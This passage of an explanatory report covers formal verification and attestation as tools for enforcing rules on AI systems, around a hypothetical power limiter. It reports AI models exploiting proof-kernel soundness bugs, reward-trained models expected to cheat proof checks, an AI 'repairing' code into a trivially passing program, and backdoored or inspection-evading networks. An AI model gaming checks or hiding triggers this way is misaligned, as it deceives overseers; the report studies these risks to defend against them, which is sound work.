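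His argument about the kernel's size seems right, and Lean's developers have partly acted on it. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, has since built a tool that constructs any Lean inductive type from five basic ones, and the team is simplifying the kernel's logic.

The argument against stored proofs is weaker when the reader distrusts the author. Without a stored proof, an outsider has to rerun the operator's proof scripts, which are programs and may be hostile, whereas an exported proof is only data. The historical point is also weaker than it was. Two days after Paulson wrote, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught every kernel mistake in a new batch. But people had found those mistakes by searching the kernel for them, not because nanoda had rejected a proof that somebody was relying on.

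### The bug hunt

The Collatz bug was one of several that summer. The Lean team had fixed another soundness bug on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found that bug with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. After the Collatz report, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the team search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, which led to six more repairs. On 24 August, de Moura published a separate postmortem on the search.

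The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists eight kernel repairs, including Hulin's and the Collatz one. Five fixed soundness bugs, one fixed a possible soundness bug, and two had no known effect on soundness. Four further changes added precautions. Two of the five soundness bugs, including the Collatz one, survived export, so they could fool someone who used comparator with the official kernel alone. An attacker could exploit the other three only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc2* (2026) records that the team also blocked a wider class of suspicious definitions later in August.

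De Moura expects such attacks to continue. In a comment reprinted by the security list Openwall (2026), he wrote that AI systems are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". It is less clear whether they will do so without instructions. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has not yet seen an AI agent try it unless somebody explicitly asked. One party to a public wager, *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, expects that agents will try it unasked, because AI companies train models by rewarding them for proofs that pass, and such training has consistently produced models that cheat. The answer may not matter much for enforcement, since a dishonest operator can ask an AI system to exploit these bugs.

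### A fault outside the kernel

In September the security company Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. It is true, but its real proofs are very long. Ilunga (2026) explains the trick in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* and stresses that it is not a kernel soundness bug.

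Lean can calculate an answer by working through the logical definitions, or by compiling them into machine code, running the code and accepting the result as an additional axiom. The two methods gave different results for one function, which cuts a piece out of a string of text. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the logical definition gave the empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole original string. Together the two results imply that an empty string is not empty, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

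A careful reader could have spotted the problem, because Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and the extra axiom appears in that list. An outsider should therefore ask which axioms a proof uses as well as whether it passes. The developers merged a fix for the memory fault about three hours after Ilunga's team reported it and removed the remaining disagreement five days after the report.

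### Verified kernels

In October, Lean began shipping with a command that exports a proof and rechecks it inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage hostile code can do. With the option "--paranoid", the command runs four kernels besides the official one (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, where the ordinary version might give a wrong answer.

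Two of the kernels, con-leche and con-ron, come with proofs of their own. Breitner first tried a checker that would justify in set theory every proof step as it ran. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, but was too slow for practical use. He then had Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, write con-leche and prove it consistent under his close supervision. By this theorem, everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning it can all be interpreted as true statements about sets. False has no such interpretation, so con-leche's algorithm can never accept a proof of it. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof, including those nobody has found.

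Con-leche is still a compiled Lean program, so a fault in Lean's compiler or in the supporting code could make it give a wrong answer. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate it into a Rust program, con-ron, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. De Moura considers it very unlikely that the Lean and Rust compilers contain the same bug.

| Kernel | Grounds for trusting it | What a user still assumes |
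|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Long use and the 2026 bug hunt | That no exploitable programming mistakes remain |
| nanoda | Separate code in another language | The same, for its own code |
| lean4lean | An unfinished verification | That it has not copied a mistake from the official kernel |
| con-leche | A proof of consistency | Sound set theory, a correct check of that proof, and a correct Lean compiler and runtime |
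| con-ron | A proof that it follows con-leche's algorithm | Sound set theory, correct checks of both proofs, a correct translation in Aeneas, and a correct Rust compiler |

The argument is partly circular because the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof, but it helps that other kernels can check it too. The set theory is a more basic assumption. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) explains that Lean's logic is free of contradiction if and only if the standard axioms of set theory, with infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals" added, are too. These cardinals are infinities so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. The paper also shows that the two systems prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Few mathematicians expect a contradiction in this extended set theory. The proof about the limiter's counter,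 however, needs only elementary arithmetic, so a sceptical outsider could have it checked in a much weaker logic.

### Who can run a check

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines long, but quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile. He recalls in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, where the proof compiled. He was therefore checking a company's proof on a computer the company had provided. That was harmless here, but an operator who wanted to deceive an inspector could tamper with the computer it supplied.

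Compiling takes a lot of computation because Lean has to run all the tactics again. Checking an exported proof takes far less. Con-leche checks the whole of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds using eight parallel threads. Another independent checker, kiota, takes 37 minutes but only 6.3 GB of memory, according to Lean's results page *Checker "kiota"*, so an ordinary laptop could run it.

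The largest public test came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides an export of the proof that unpacks to 61.6 GB. The checker con-leche accepted it in three and a quarter minutes, using 64 threads and about 50 GB of memory, while nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80 threads. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean declined the proof because they did not support one of its types, but a newer version of con-leche supports it.

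Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the proof and obtained the same export file. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several kernels, including con-leche and con-ron, had accepted the export, and that two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem was Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis. None of these people needed to trust Alpöge, and anyone without a large computer could choose which of the many people with one to rely on. Fewer people would probably volunteer to check a proof about a regulator's power switch.

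The proof for the limiter as described has only a handful of steps, so checking it takes little computing power. The proof for a realistic enforcement system could be much larger. De Moura says the current method of external checking does not scale to the largest Lean projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines. He says Lean needs more compact export files and a way to recheck only what has changed. Until Lean has these, rival states and universities could check a very large proof themselves, but most citizens would have to rely on someone else's report.

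### What bug reports can measure

The bug reports show that serious faults existed and how quickly Lean's developers repair the ones they know about, but not how many remain. Breitner recalls that people found very few soundness bugs for years, until a short spike in 2026 when AI models became good at looking for them. Few had been found earlier partly because the searches were weaker. If reports now become rare again, the kernel may have improved, or the current models may have found all the bugs they can.

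Ecologists estimate how many animals they have missed by comparing separate searches, and the same method can estimate how many bugs remain undiscovered. If one search finds ten bugs, a second finds eight, and four appear on both lists, the searchers have found 14 bugs out of an estimated total of 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. This works only if the searches are independent and the bugs are about equally easy to find. Searchers who use similar AI models will tend to find the same bugs, which makes the estimate too low. For the nanoda bug, nobody knows whether Kumar's model found it independently or used an existing description of it.

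Once a checker is repaired, outsiders can at least recheck old decisions by running the limiter's certificate through the new version. If the certificate passes, the known bug did not matter. If it fails, the operator has to find a valid proof or switch the limiter off, and the regulator has to examine every cut the limiter made in the meantime.

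## Verification projects: what has been proved about real software and neural networks

Outsiders gain little from a sound checker if nobody can produce proofs about the programs that operators run. For decades such proofs took experts years, and few organisations could afford them. In 2026 AI models began to write proofs millions of lines long in weeks. Both before and since then, most bugs found in verified systems have been in parts that the proofs leave out or assume are correct.

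### The record before AI wrote the proofs

The best-known verified program is seL4, the operating-system kernel that Paulson used as an example against Fetzer. It has about 8,700 lines of C. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved in *seL4* (2009) that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. The proof took about twenty person-years, roughly ten times the effort of designing and writing the kernel. Testing had found 16 bugs in the code, and work on the proof exposed another 144. The proof assumed that the C compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct.

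DARPA, the American defence research agency, then tested seL4 against attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). Engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. *The HACMS Program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the trials. A team of professional attackers had easily taken over the quadcopter with its original software. Given six weeks and the full source code, they found no way into the rebuilt version. On the helicopter, they were allowed to start with complete control of one compartment of the onboard computer. They could crash that compartment, but they could not break out of it or disturb the flight.

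The attackers failed even though they had the source code, which is encouraging for a scheme that depends on publication. Still, the test lasted only six weeks, and a state that wanted to disable a power limiter could keep trying for years.

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program does. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 new bugs, found by feeding randomly generated programs to many compilers over three years. Every compiler tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. The wrong-code bugs in CompCert were in its front end, which was unverified at the time. Two other faults arose because CompCert's model of the processor did not limit the size of a number in a certain instruction. CompCert's developer then extended the proof to more of the front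 end, and six years of processor time spent on testing after that found no wrong-code bugs.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the shims, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. In one system the proof assumed that each message would arrive at most once, but the shim used a network protocol that can deliver duplicates.
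- Three were in the specifications.
- Two were in the verification tools, and could make a tool report success for a program that it had not verified.

They found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered. The power limiter would also have shims, such as the code that reads the meter and the code that drives the switch. If the meter's driver delivered the same high reading 600 times after a communications fault, the gatekeeper would allow a cut after a single second of excess power, even though the proof of line (1) would still be correct.

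### Turning tests into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, showed how much AI had changed the effort needed to verify software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use).

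Writing a specification for each library would have taken a great deal of work, so the team reused tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project looks for bugs by feeding random data to libraries through small test programs called fuzz harnesses. A harness takes a string of bytes, passes it to some of the library's functions and crashes if something goes wrong. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, give an independent account of how the team turned harnesses into theorems:

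1. The team compiles the library and the harness into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor with a publicly available design standard. The compiler adds checks that turn hidden memory errors into visible crashes.
2. Software combines the program with a mathematical description of the processor and of Linux, and generates the theorem automatically. The theorem states that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally.
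3. Claude writes a proof for Rocq, a proof assistant, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude discovers a real bug, it repairs the library. The software then generates a new theorem about the repaired program, and Claude proves that instead.

The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could cover them all. The team produced proofs for 239 harnesses, totalling 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A typical program had 18,000 instructions and a proof of about 600,000 lines, or roughly 33 lines per instruction (OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow, which lets data spill into neighbouring memory, in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. Some others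 appear only with inputs tens of megabytes long, which random testing rarely covers.

In step 4, the AI model could cheat by "repairing" a program so that it stops immediately, since a program that does nothing never crashes. The team therefore penalised repairs during the search, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a repair affects, and logged every change for audit. An operator who lets an AI model adjust the power limiter until a proof succeeds would need similar precautions because, as the first section noted, a limiter that never cuts the power satisfies both lines of the rule.

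The trusted base consists of the harness, the theorem, the models of RISC-V and Linux, Rocq, and the computer Rocq runs on. Lim and colleagues, who have worked on fuzzing for a decade, object to the harness because harnesses usually make one fixed series of calls to a library, whereas real programs use the library in many other ways.

They illustrate this with an invented library that reads data in pieces. Its harness opens a stream of data, reads from it once and closes it. The library has a bug that makes it compare each request with the total length of the stream instead of with what is left. The two are the same on a first read, so the harness never crashes, and a proof that it never crashes is correct. But a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream gets 16 bytes from beyond the end, which might contain somebody's password.

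To see how much this matters in practice, they examined 29 of the 32 subjects whose proofs are public and found that the harness mentions, on average, only 22.1 per cent of the functions a library offers. The figure is 58 per cent for the compression library zlib, 6.5 per cent for cJSON and 0.7 per cent for the web accelerator Varnish. These percentages overstate how much the proofs cover, since a harness may call a function in only one of the many ways that other programs would. But a harness's author may have picked the functions that handle untrusted data, where a bug does the most damage, and a simple count doesn't reflect that.

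A limiter could have the same problem. Suppose its developers wrote a test that starts the limiter, feeds it arbitrary readings until the first cut, waits for the power to come back, and then stops. An AI model could prove that the test succeeds for every possible series of readings. Now suppose the limiter's program doesn't reset its timer after it restores the power. The second cut would never end, which breaks line (2), but the proof about the test would still be valid. A regulator who announced that the limiter was "verified" would mislead people, even if the statement was literally true.

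Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that treat the input as a list of instructions specifying which function to call next and with what values. The harness skips any call that the library's documentation forbids, so a proof about it would cover every program that uses the library correctly. AI agents wrote the harnesses, which reach 89.3 per cent of the functions on average, and the team then reviewed them by hand. Proving them is harder because calls can follow each other indefinitely, so a proof needs an invariant, like the one about the limiter's counter, that holds after every call. The team has not proved the harnesses but has published them as a challenge. It left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two cryptographic libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because people could not properly review a harness of that size.

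### Proving the machine code

A proof about source code, the text that programmers write, needs a second premise before it applies to the machine code that runs:

(the source code meets the specification) and (the compiler preserved its behaviour) → (the machine code meets the specification)

Compilers are large programs, and Yang and colleagues' results show that the second premise sometimes fails. One remedy is a verified compiler such as CompCert. Another is to prove afterwards that a particular translation was correct, which researchers have done for seL4. Anthropic and Theorem instead proved the conclusion directly, starting from the instructions in the finished file. If the compiler introduces an error that breaks the specification, whether by accident or because someone tampered with it, the theorem about the file is false and a sound checker will not accept any proof of it. This is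 the reasoning behind proof-carrying code, applied to everything that produced the file.

The Ethereum Foundation lists what readers must trust in a proof about SP1, a system for proving that a computation was done correctly. Its engineers extracted the rules from Rust code and translated them into Lean. Readers have to trust the tools that did this and assume that later processing, such as compilation, does not change what the rules mean.

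In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan, who later traced the false Collatz proof, tested a version of zlib that had been verified in Lean. He reports on his website, kirancodes.me, that he found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program depends on. His tests ran the program 105 million times and found no memory errors in the application code, according to a passage reprinted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). He also found a bug that could make the program stop working. The proofs covered neither bug. A proof about the whole compiled file would have had to cover the runtime, because the file includes the runtime's instructions.

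RISC-V processors are less common than the x86 processors in most servers, so the October proofs do not apply directly to the versions of the libraries that most people use. A week later, the security companies Zellic and V12 published a proof about a complete x86 program, from the moment Linux starts it to the moment it exits. According to Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, this was difficult because the standard library on x86 runs about ten times as many distinct instructions before an ordinary C program reaches its own first instruction as the simpler library used on RISC-V. A routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the simpler library and 316 in the speed-optimized version that the team had to verify.

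The theorem assumes a particular processor model, a Linux kernel that always grants requests for memory, and no interference from outside the process. It also allows the program to crash during start-up, as long as it does nothing forbidden first, and its main guarantee covers only runs that get past start-up. A crash may be harmless in a test program, but a limiter that crashed after cutting the power would never restore it. Outsiders reading the theorem should therefore check which failures it allows.

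Google DeepMind's project in November had a more ambitious specification, which required that a program's encryption protect people's messages as well as that the program never crash. Its AI agents, called AlphaProof Code, examined the code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The agents proved confidentiality and authenticity against attackers with ordinary computers, assuming that the basic cryptographic operations are secure. They also proved that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages, and that the conversation can become secure again afterward. A separate proof, in a more abstract model, shows that the first exchange of keys stays secret against a future quantum computer.

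EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, resting on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of the processor. Kohli and Chaudhuri's own announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026), gives the figure as "over three million lines". The work took four weeks. Like the October proofs, it concerns a small program linked to the library. This program sets up conversations between two people and exchanges messages. The work excludes key generation, so the theorem does not rule out a fault that made Signal's keys easy to guess.

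The trusted text is about 250 times shorter than the proof. A careful reader covering 200 lines an hour would still need 130 hours to read it, and would have to understand both cryptography and processors. Some of this effort can be reused, because many projects can share one description of a processor. The security specifications apply only to Signal, so readers have to study new ones for the next program.

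DeepMind's team also checked whether its specification could detect real faults by putting two historical bugs back into test versions of the program. The agents proved that each version violated a security theorem. Outsiders could ask the power limiter's operator to publish a broken version that cuts the power after 60 high readings, with a proof that it violates line (1). If nobody could prove the violation, the formal version of line (1) would probably be weaker than it looks. Such a check covers only the faults that somebody thinks to include.

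These projects make it plausible that a well-funded regulator could obtain a proof about every instruction in a limiter's gatekeeper. The proof would still depend on a correct model of the processor, although lowRISC has an open proof, with some caveats, that the design of its Ibex processor matches the official description of RISC-V. Outsiders would also need evidence that the operator is running the file the proof covers.

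### What people can prove about a neural network

None of these proofs is about an AI model. A neural network is also a program, and its code is short and fairly easy to verify. But its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers set by training rather than written by someone with a proof in mind.

Researchers usually prove bounds on a network's outputs over a set of inputs. If f is the network, X the set of inputs and Y the set of acceptable outputs, the theorem has the form

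∀x in X: f(x) is in Y.

In image recognition, for example, X might contain every picture that differs from a given photograph by at most one per cent in the brightness of each pixel, and Y might be the outputs for which "stop sign" scores highest.

Suppose the limiter used a tiny network to turn a site's power use into an overload score. Let x be the power use divided by the licensed limit, and let the score be

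y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

Each "max" is one artificial neuron, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The task is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between 0 and 2.

The fastest method works out a range for each neuron separately. The first neuron gives between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim, because they allow the first neuron to be at its highest while the second is at its lowest, which cannot happen. A verifier can then split the problem into two cases. When x is at most 1, the second neuron gives zero, so y = x, which is at most 1. When x is above 1, both neurons are active and y = x − (x − 1) = 1. This proves that the score never exceeds 1.

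Each neuron that could be either active or inactive may require another split, so a network with n such neurons could need up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so computer scientists expect some instances to take impractically long with any method. Their examples came from an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft, made of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. They proved, for example, that the system gives no warning when the other aircraft is far away.

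Verifiers have since improved a great deal. In an annual contest, VNN-COMP, teams run their tools on the same networks and questions, usually with a few minutes for each question. Eight teams took part in 2025, and α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021. The contest's networks range from those aircraft controllers, with about 13,000 parameters each, to an image classifier with 138 million. Difficulty depends less on a network's size than on how many neurons are undecided and how large the set of inputs is. The questions about the largest classifier concern small changes to individual images. The contest's vision transformers, which resemble the networks behind today's language models, had fewer than 100,000 parameters, because multiplying one uncertain quantity by another quickly loosens the bounds.

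The AI model in an enforcement system might have a million times as many parameters. Even if verifiers could handle a model that large, somebody would still have to define X and Y. The changes to a photograph form a simple set of numbers, but nobody knows how to write down the set of all documents a data centre might submit to an inspector, or a formula for the conclusion a reasonable inspector would draw from each.

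Ammann writes in the second *Safeguarded AI* thesis that it may be intractable to prove directly that a network controlling a power grid keeps it stable. She suggests that AI models search for neural certificates instead. One type assigns each state of the grid a number that measures how far it is from balance. If the number falls at every step until the grid reaches balance, the grid must settle down, and nobody has to calculate its whole future. Finding a suitable measure is hard, but training a network to supply one can work where people fail. The checker still has to confirm that the number falls from every state in the region concerned. When both the controller and the measure are neural networks, this again requires bounding outputs over a set of inputs, so the same limits on size apply.

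### Rounding errors

Many proofs about networks also assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers store numbers to a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, although the two are equal in ordinary arithmetic. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in whatever order is fastest, so the same network can give slightly different answers on different machines.

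These errors are usually tiny, but an attacker can look for places where they matter. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, adjusted images until a verifier only just declared them safe from small changes. They then searched within the supposedly safe range and found changes that altered the network's answer. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks that exploit rounding in the verifier itself, causing it to certify one that had a hidden trigger.

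*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents networks that detect the order and precision of the machine's arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. An operator could have such a network pass an inspection on one type of computer and then deploy it on another. Outsiders would have the right parameters and an apparently valid proof, but would still be wrong about what the system does.

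A verifier can guard against rounding errors by rounding its own bounds outwards and leaving a margin. If it proves that a score stays below 1.4, and that rounding on the deployed machine can add at most 0.1, then the score that machine computes stays below 1.5. The proof must account for the order in which the machine does its calculations, or allow for every possible order, which makes the bounds looser. The gatekeeper's counter avoids the problem because it uses only small whole numbers, which computers store exactly.

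Outsiders cannot simply rely on examining the network by other means. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide a way of changing its answers that no efficient test will find.

### Leaving the network unproven

Engineers have long had a way to use a component they cannot verify. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes a design called Simplex, in which a sophisticated controller normally runs the system, a simple and reliable one stands by, and a small piece of decision logic switches between them. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose main flight controller used new control laws and whose backup used those of the older 747.

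The difficult part is switching to the fallback controller early enough. Let R be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. The gatekeeper allows a command only if every state that could follow, according to the world model, is in R. Otherwise it switches to the fallback. If the system starts in R, it never leaves, because permitted commands and the fallback's actions lead only to states in R. The proof covers the gatekeeper, the fallback and the world model but not the sophisticated controller, which can therefore be a neural network of any size with any number of backdoors.

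The power limiter's 23-hour timer is a fallback of this kind for line (2). At 23 and a half hours, the limiter would not yet have broken a rule, but it might no longer have enough time to restore the power. For line (1), the fallback is to leave the power on.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues built this kind of system for a small ground robot in *VeriPhy* (2018), with proofs that extend from the physics of its motion to the machine code. Their monitor checks each command and whether the robot's measured movements match the world model. If the movements don't match, the fallback takes over, but by then the guarantee no longer holds because it assumed the model was accurate.

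The limiter's rule so far only forbids things, which makes the fallback easy. A regulator would probably also want the limiter to act:

(3) ∀t: (∀s from t − 60 min to t: m(s) > L) → Cut(t)

This requires a cut once the readings have been above the limit for an hour. The gatekeeper can enforce it by sending the command itself when its counter reaches 3,600. The AI model then has discretion only between the tenth and sixtieth minutes, and the proof covers all three lines whatever it decides. But the AI model could stay within the rule while always cutting off one company after ten minutes and giving its competitor the full hour. The regulator could narrow the gap between the two times. Closing the gap completely would leave the AI model with nothing to decide, so the regulator could remove it.

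Leaving the network unproven therefore works well when a short program can check every condition in the rule, such as excess power. A short program can't check whether a site is training a dangerous AI model, so a limiter enforcing that rule would need an AI model to examine the evidence. Engineers could prove that the gatekeeper never allows a cut unless that model's score has stayed above 0.9 for ten minutes, but the proof would cover only how the gatekeeper uses the scores. The model that produces them would be back in the trusted base, along with any backdoor its developer had planted to protect a favoured site.

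A regulator could instead let the AI model only alert an inspector, and have the gatekeeper refuse any cut without the inspector's digital signature. A short program can check a signature, so the proof would again cover the whole condition. But outsiders would have to trust the inspector, and the limiter could act only as fast as he did.

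## Security demonstrations: showing that the running system is the proven one

Even if every kernel accepts the proof about the power limiter's program, the operator may have installed a different program on the limiter, which sits in a locked room that most outsiders will never enter. Ammann raises this problem in her 2026 thesis for ARIA. She thinks that research on zero-knowledge proofs, supply-chain security and confidential computing (hardware that shields a running program even from the machine's owner) is relevant, but that all three areas need further work to suit systems of this size.

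Outsiders can follow the program through four stages. Engineers turn source code into a program file, a public record lists the file, a machine reports that it is running the file, and a factory makes the chip that signs the report.

### From source code to program file

If the proof is about source code, somebody has to show that the installed file came from that code. A proof about the finished machine code, like those of October 2026, removes this step for the properties it covers. Otherwise, outsiders can compile the published source and compare the result with the operator's file. They only need to compare fingerprints, which are short strings that a standard function computes from files of any length, because nobody knows how to construct two files with the same fingerprint.

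The comparison often fails even when everyone is honest, because compilers write dates and folder names into their output or process files in a varying order. Developers make builds reproducible by removing these differences, so that the same source always gives the same file, bit for bit. The volunteers behind Debian, a version of Linux, have done this for most of its tens of thousands of packages.

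Reproducible builds can expose tampering like the 2020 attack on SolarWinds. Intruders broke into the computers on which the company built its network-management software and altered the code during the build. Anyone who reviewed the stored source code saw nothing wrong, but up to 18,000 customers received a file with a backdoor and the company's genuine signature. A second build on a clean computer would have produced a different file. If someone tampers with the limiter's program in this way, one honest person who rebuilds it can report the mismatch, and others can confirm it by repeating the build.

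But reproducible builds don't help if the compiler is corrupt, because everyone who repeats the build uses the same compiler and gets the same backdoor. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described such an attack in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He changed a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. He then made it insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself, so he could delete them from the compiler's source code. Anyone who compiled the clean source with the corrupt compiler got another corrupt compiler.

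David A. Wheeler published an answer in 2005 and extended it in his 2009 dissertation. Suppose a compiler comes as a program file A with source code S, and its developers say that they made A by compiling S with A itself. Wheeler's test uses a second, unrelated compiler, T:

1. Compile S with T. The result, B, differs from A byte for byte, because T translates differently, but it should behave as S prescribes.
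2. Compile S with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A.

If A has not been tampered with, A and B are both translations of S, so they should produce the same output when they compile it. Compiling S with A produces A again, and compiling it with B produces C, so A and C should match exactly. If A contains Thompson's trick, C will differ from A, because the trick is missing from S and therefore from B. The test misses the attack only if T contains a trick that adds exactly the same code. Wheeler tried the method on several compilers, including GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

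Outsiders who do all this must still trust that nobody corrupted both compilers in the same way and that the computers running the test are sound. They can choose the second compiler and the computers themselves, so the operator has no particular advantage at this stage.

### From the program file to a public record

An operator could still publish one file and install another, or give different files to different inspectors. A transparency log makes it harder to give inspectors different files, because it is a public list that anyone can add to and nobody can alter unnoticed. Google engineers designed such logs for the certificates that identify websites, after intruders at the Dutch company DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google in 2011 and somebody used them to spy on people in Iran. With a log, website owners can look up every certificate issued for their sites.

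For the limiter, the log would list every release. Let h₁ to h₄ be the fingerprints of the first four releases, and let H be the function that computes fingerprints. The keeper of the log publishes a single value:

R = H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) )

Changing any release changes R. To show that the third release is in the log, the keeper supplies h₄ and H(h₁, h₂), and an outsider combines them with h₃ and checks that the result is R. The number of fingerprints needed grows very slowly with the length of the log, and about 20 are enough for a million releases. An outsider can use a similar calculation to confirm that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged.

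A dishonest keeper can maintain two logs and show each to different people. Outsiders can catch this by comparing their values of R, or they can rely on witnesses, independent bodies that sign a new R only if it extends the last one they signed. Outsiders who rely on witnesses have to trust that the keeper hasn't corrupted too many of them.

The log should also hold each version of the specification, so that if an operator changes "24 h" to "48 h" to make a proof succeed, the change stays on record. Somebody still has to check the log for such changes, as website owners have to check certificate logs for false certificates.

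### From the public record to the running machine

Attestation is meant to connect the log to a particular machine. The process has four steps:

1. The chip's maker puts a secret key in the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When a program starts, the chip computes the program's fingerprint, h.
3. An outsider sends the machine a random number, n.
4. The chip signs h and n together. The outsider checks the signature and n, then looks for h in the log.

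The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old report. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that such hardware can both hide a computation from a cloud company and sign a statement that it ran the customer's code.

Apple has used attestation on a large scale since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that researchers generally cannot verify a cloud service's promise not to record users' data, because a new version might start recording it without their noticing. Apple therefore promised to publish the software of every production release and list it in a tamper-proof log. It also promised that users' devices would send data only to machines that attest to running listed software (quoted in Willison, 2024).

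*Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (MacRumors, 2024) reports that researchers can check the log's consistency, start a release on their own Mac and modify it to see how it behaves. Apple released source code for only some components, so researchers have to work from machine code for the rest. Ordinary users can now export the attestation records for their own requests and verify them with Apple's tools. *Apple Intelligence Reports* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Howard Oakley, who found the records hard to read and wrote an app for browsing the reports that contain them.

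Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in Private Cloud Compute that earned one of the security company's researchers $150,000 from Apple's reward scheme. The discovery counts in favour of letting outsiders examine the software. But a machine running the flawed release would have passed attestation, because attestation identifies the software and doesn't check it for flaws.

Some of the assurance also depends on trusting people. Apple commissioned an independent auditor to examine its controls over the system that prepares machines for the service, and users have to take the auditor's word for the result.

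In Apple's scheme, a phone can withhold its data from a machine that fails the check, but a data centre's owner cannot refuse to have the power cut. Engineers could instead build the power switch to accept only commands signed with a key that the logged program generated when it started and that the chip's attestation report authenticates. The owner could then inspect the switch on his own site, without entering the operator's building. The operator would need to forge an attestation report to control the switch with a different program.

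Even a genuine attestation report may describe the wrong machine. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. He found that a user can verify a legitimate server but then send encrypted data to a malicious one, because attestation establishes which software is running but not where it is running. The team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The weakness affected Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages with AI. An operator could exploit it by keeping one genuine limiter for inspectors to query while a different machine controls when the power is cut.

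### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

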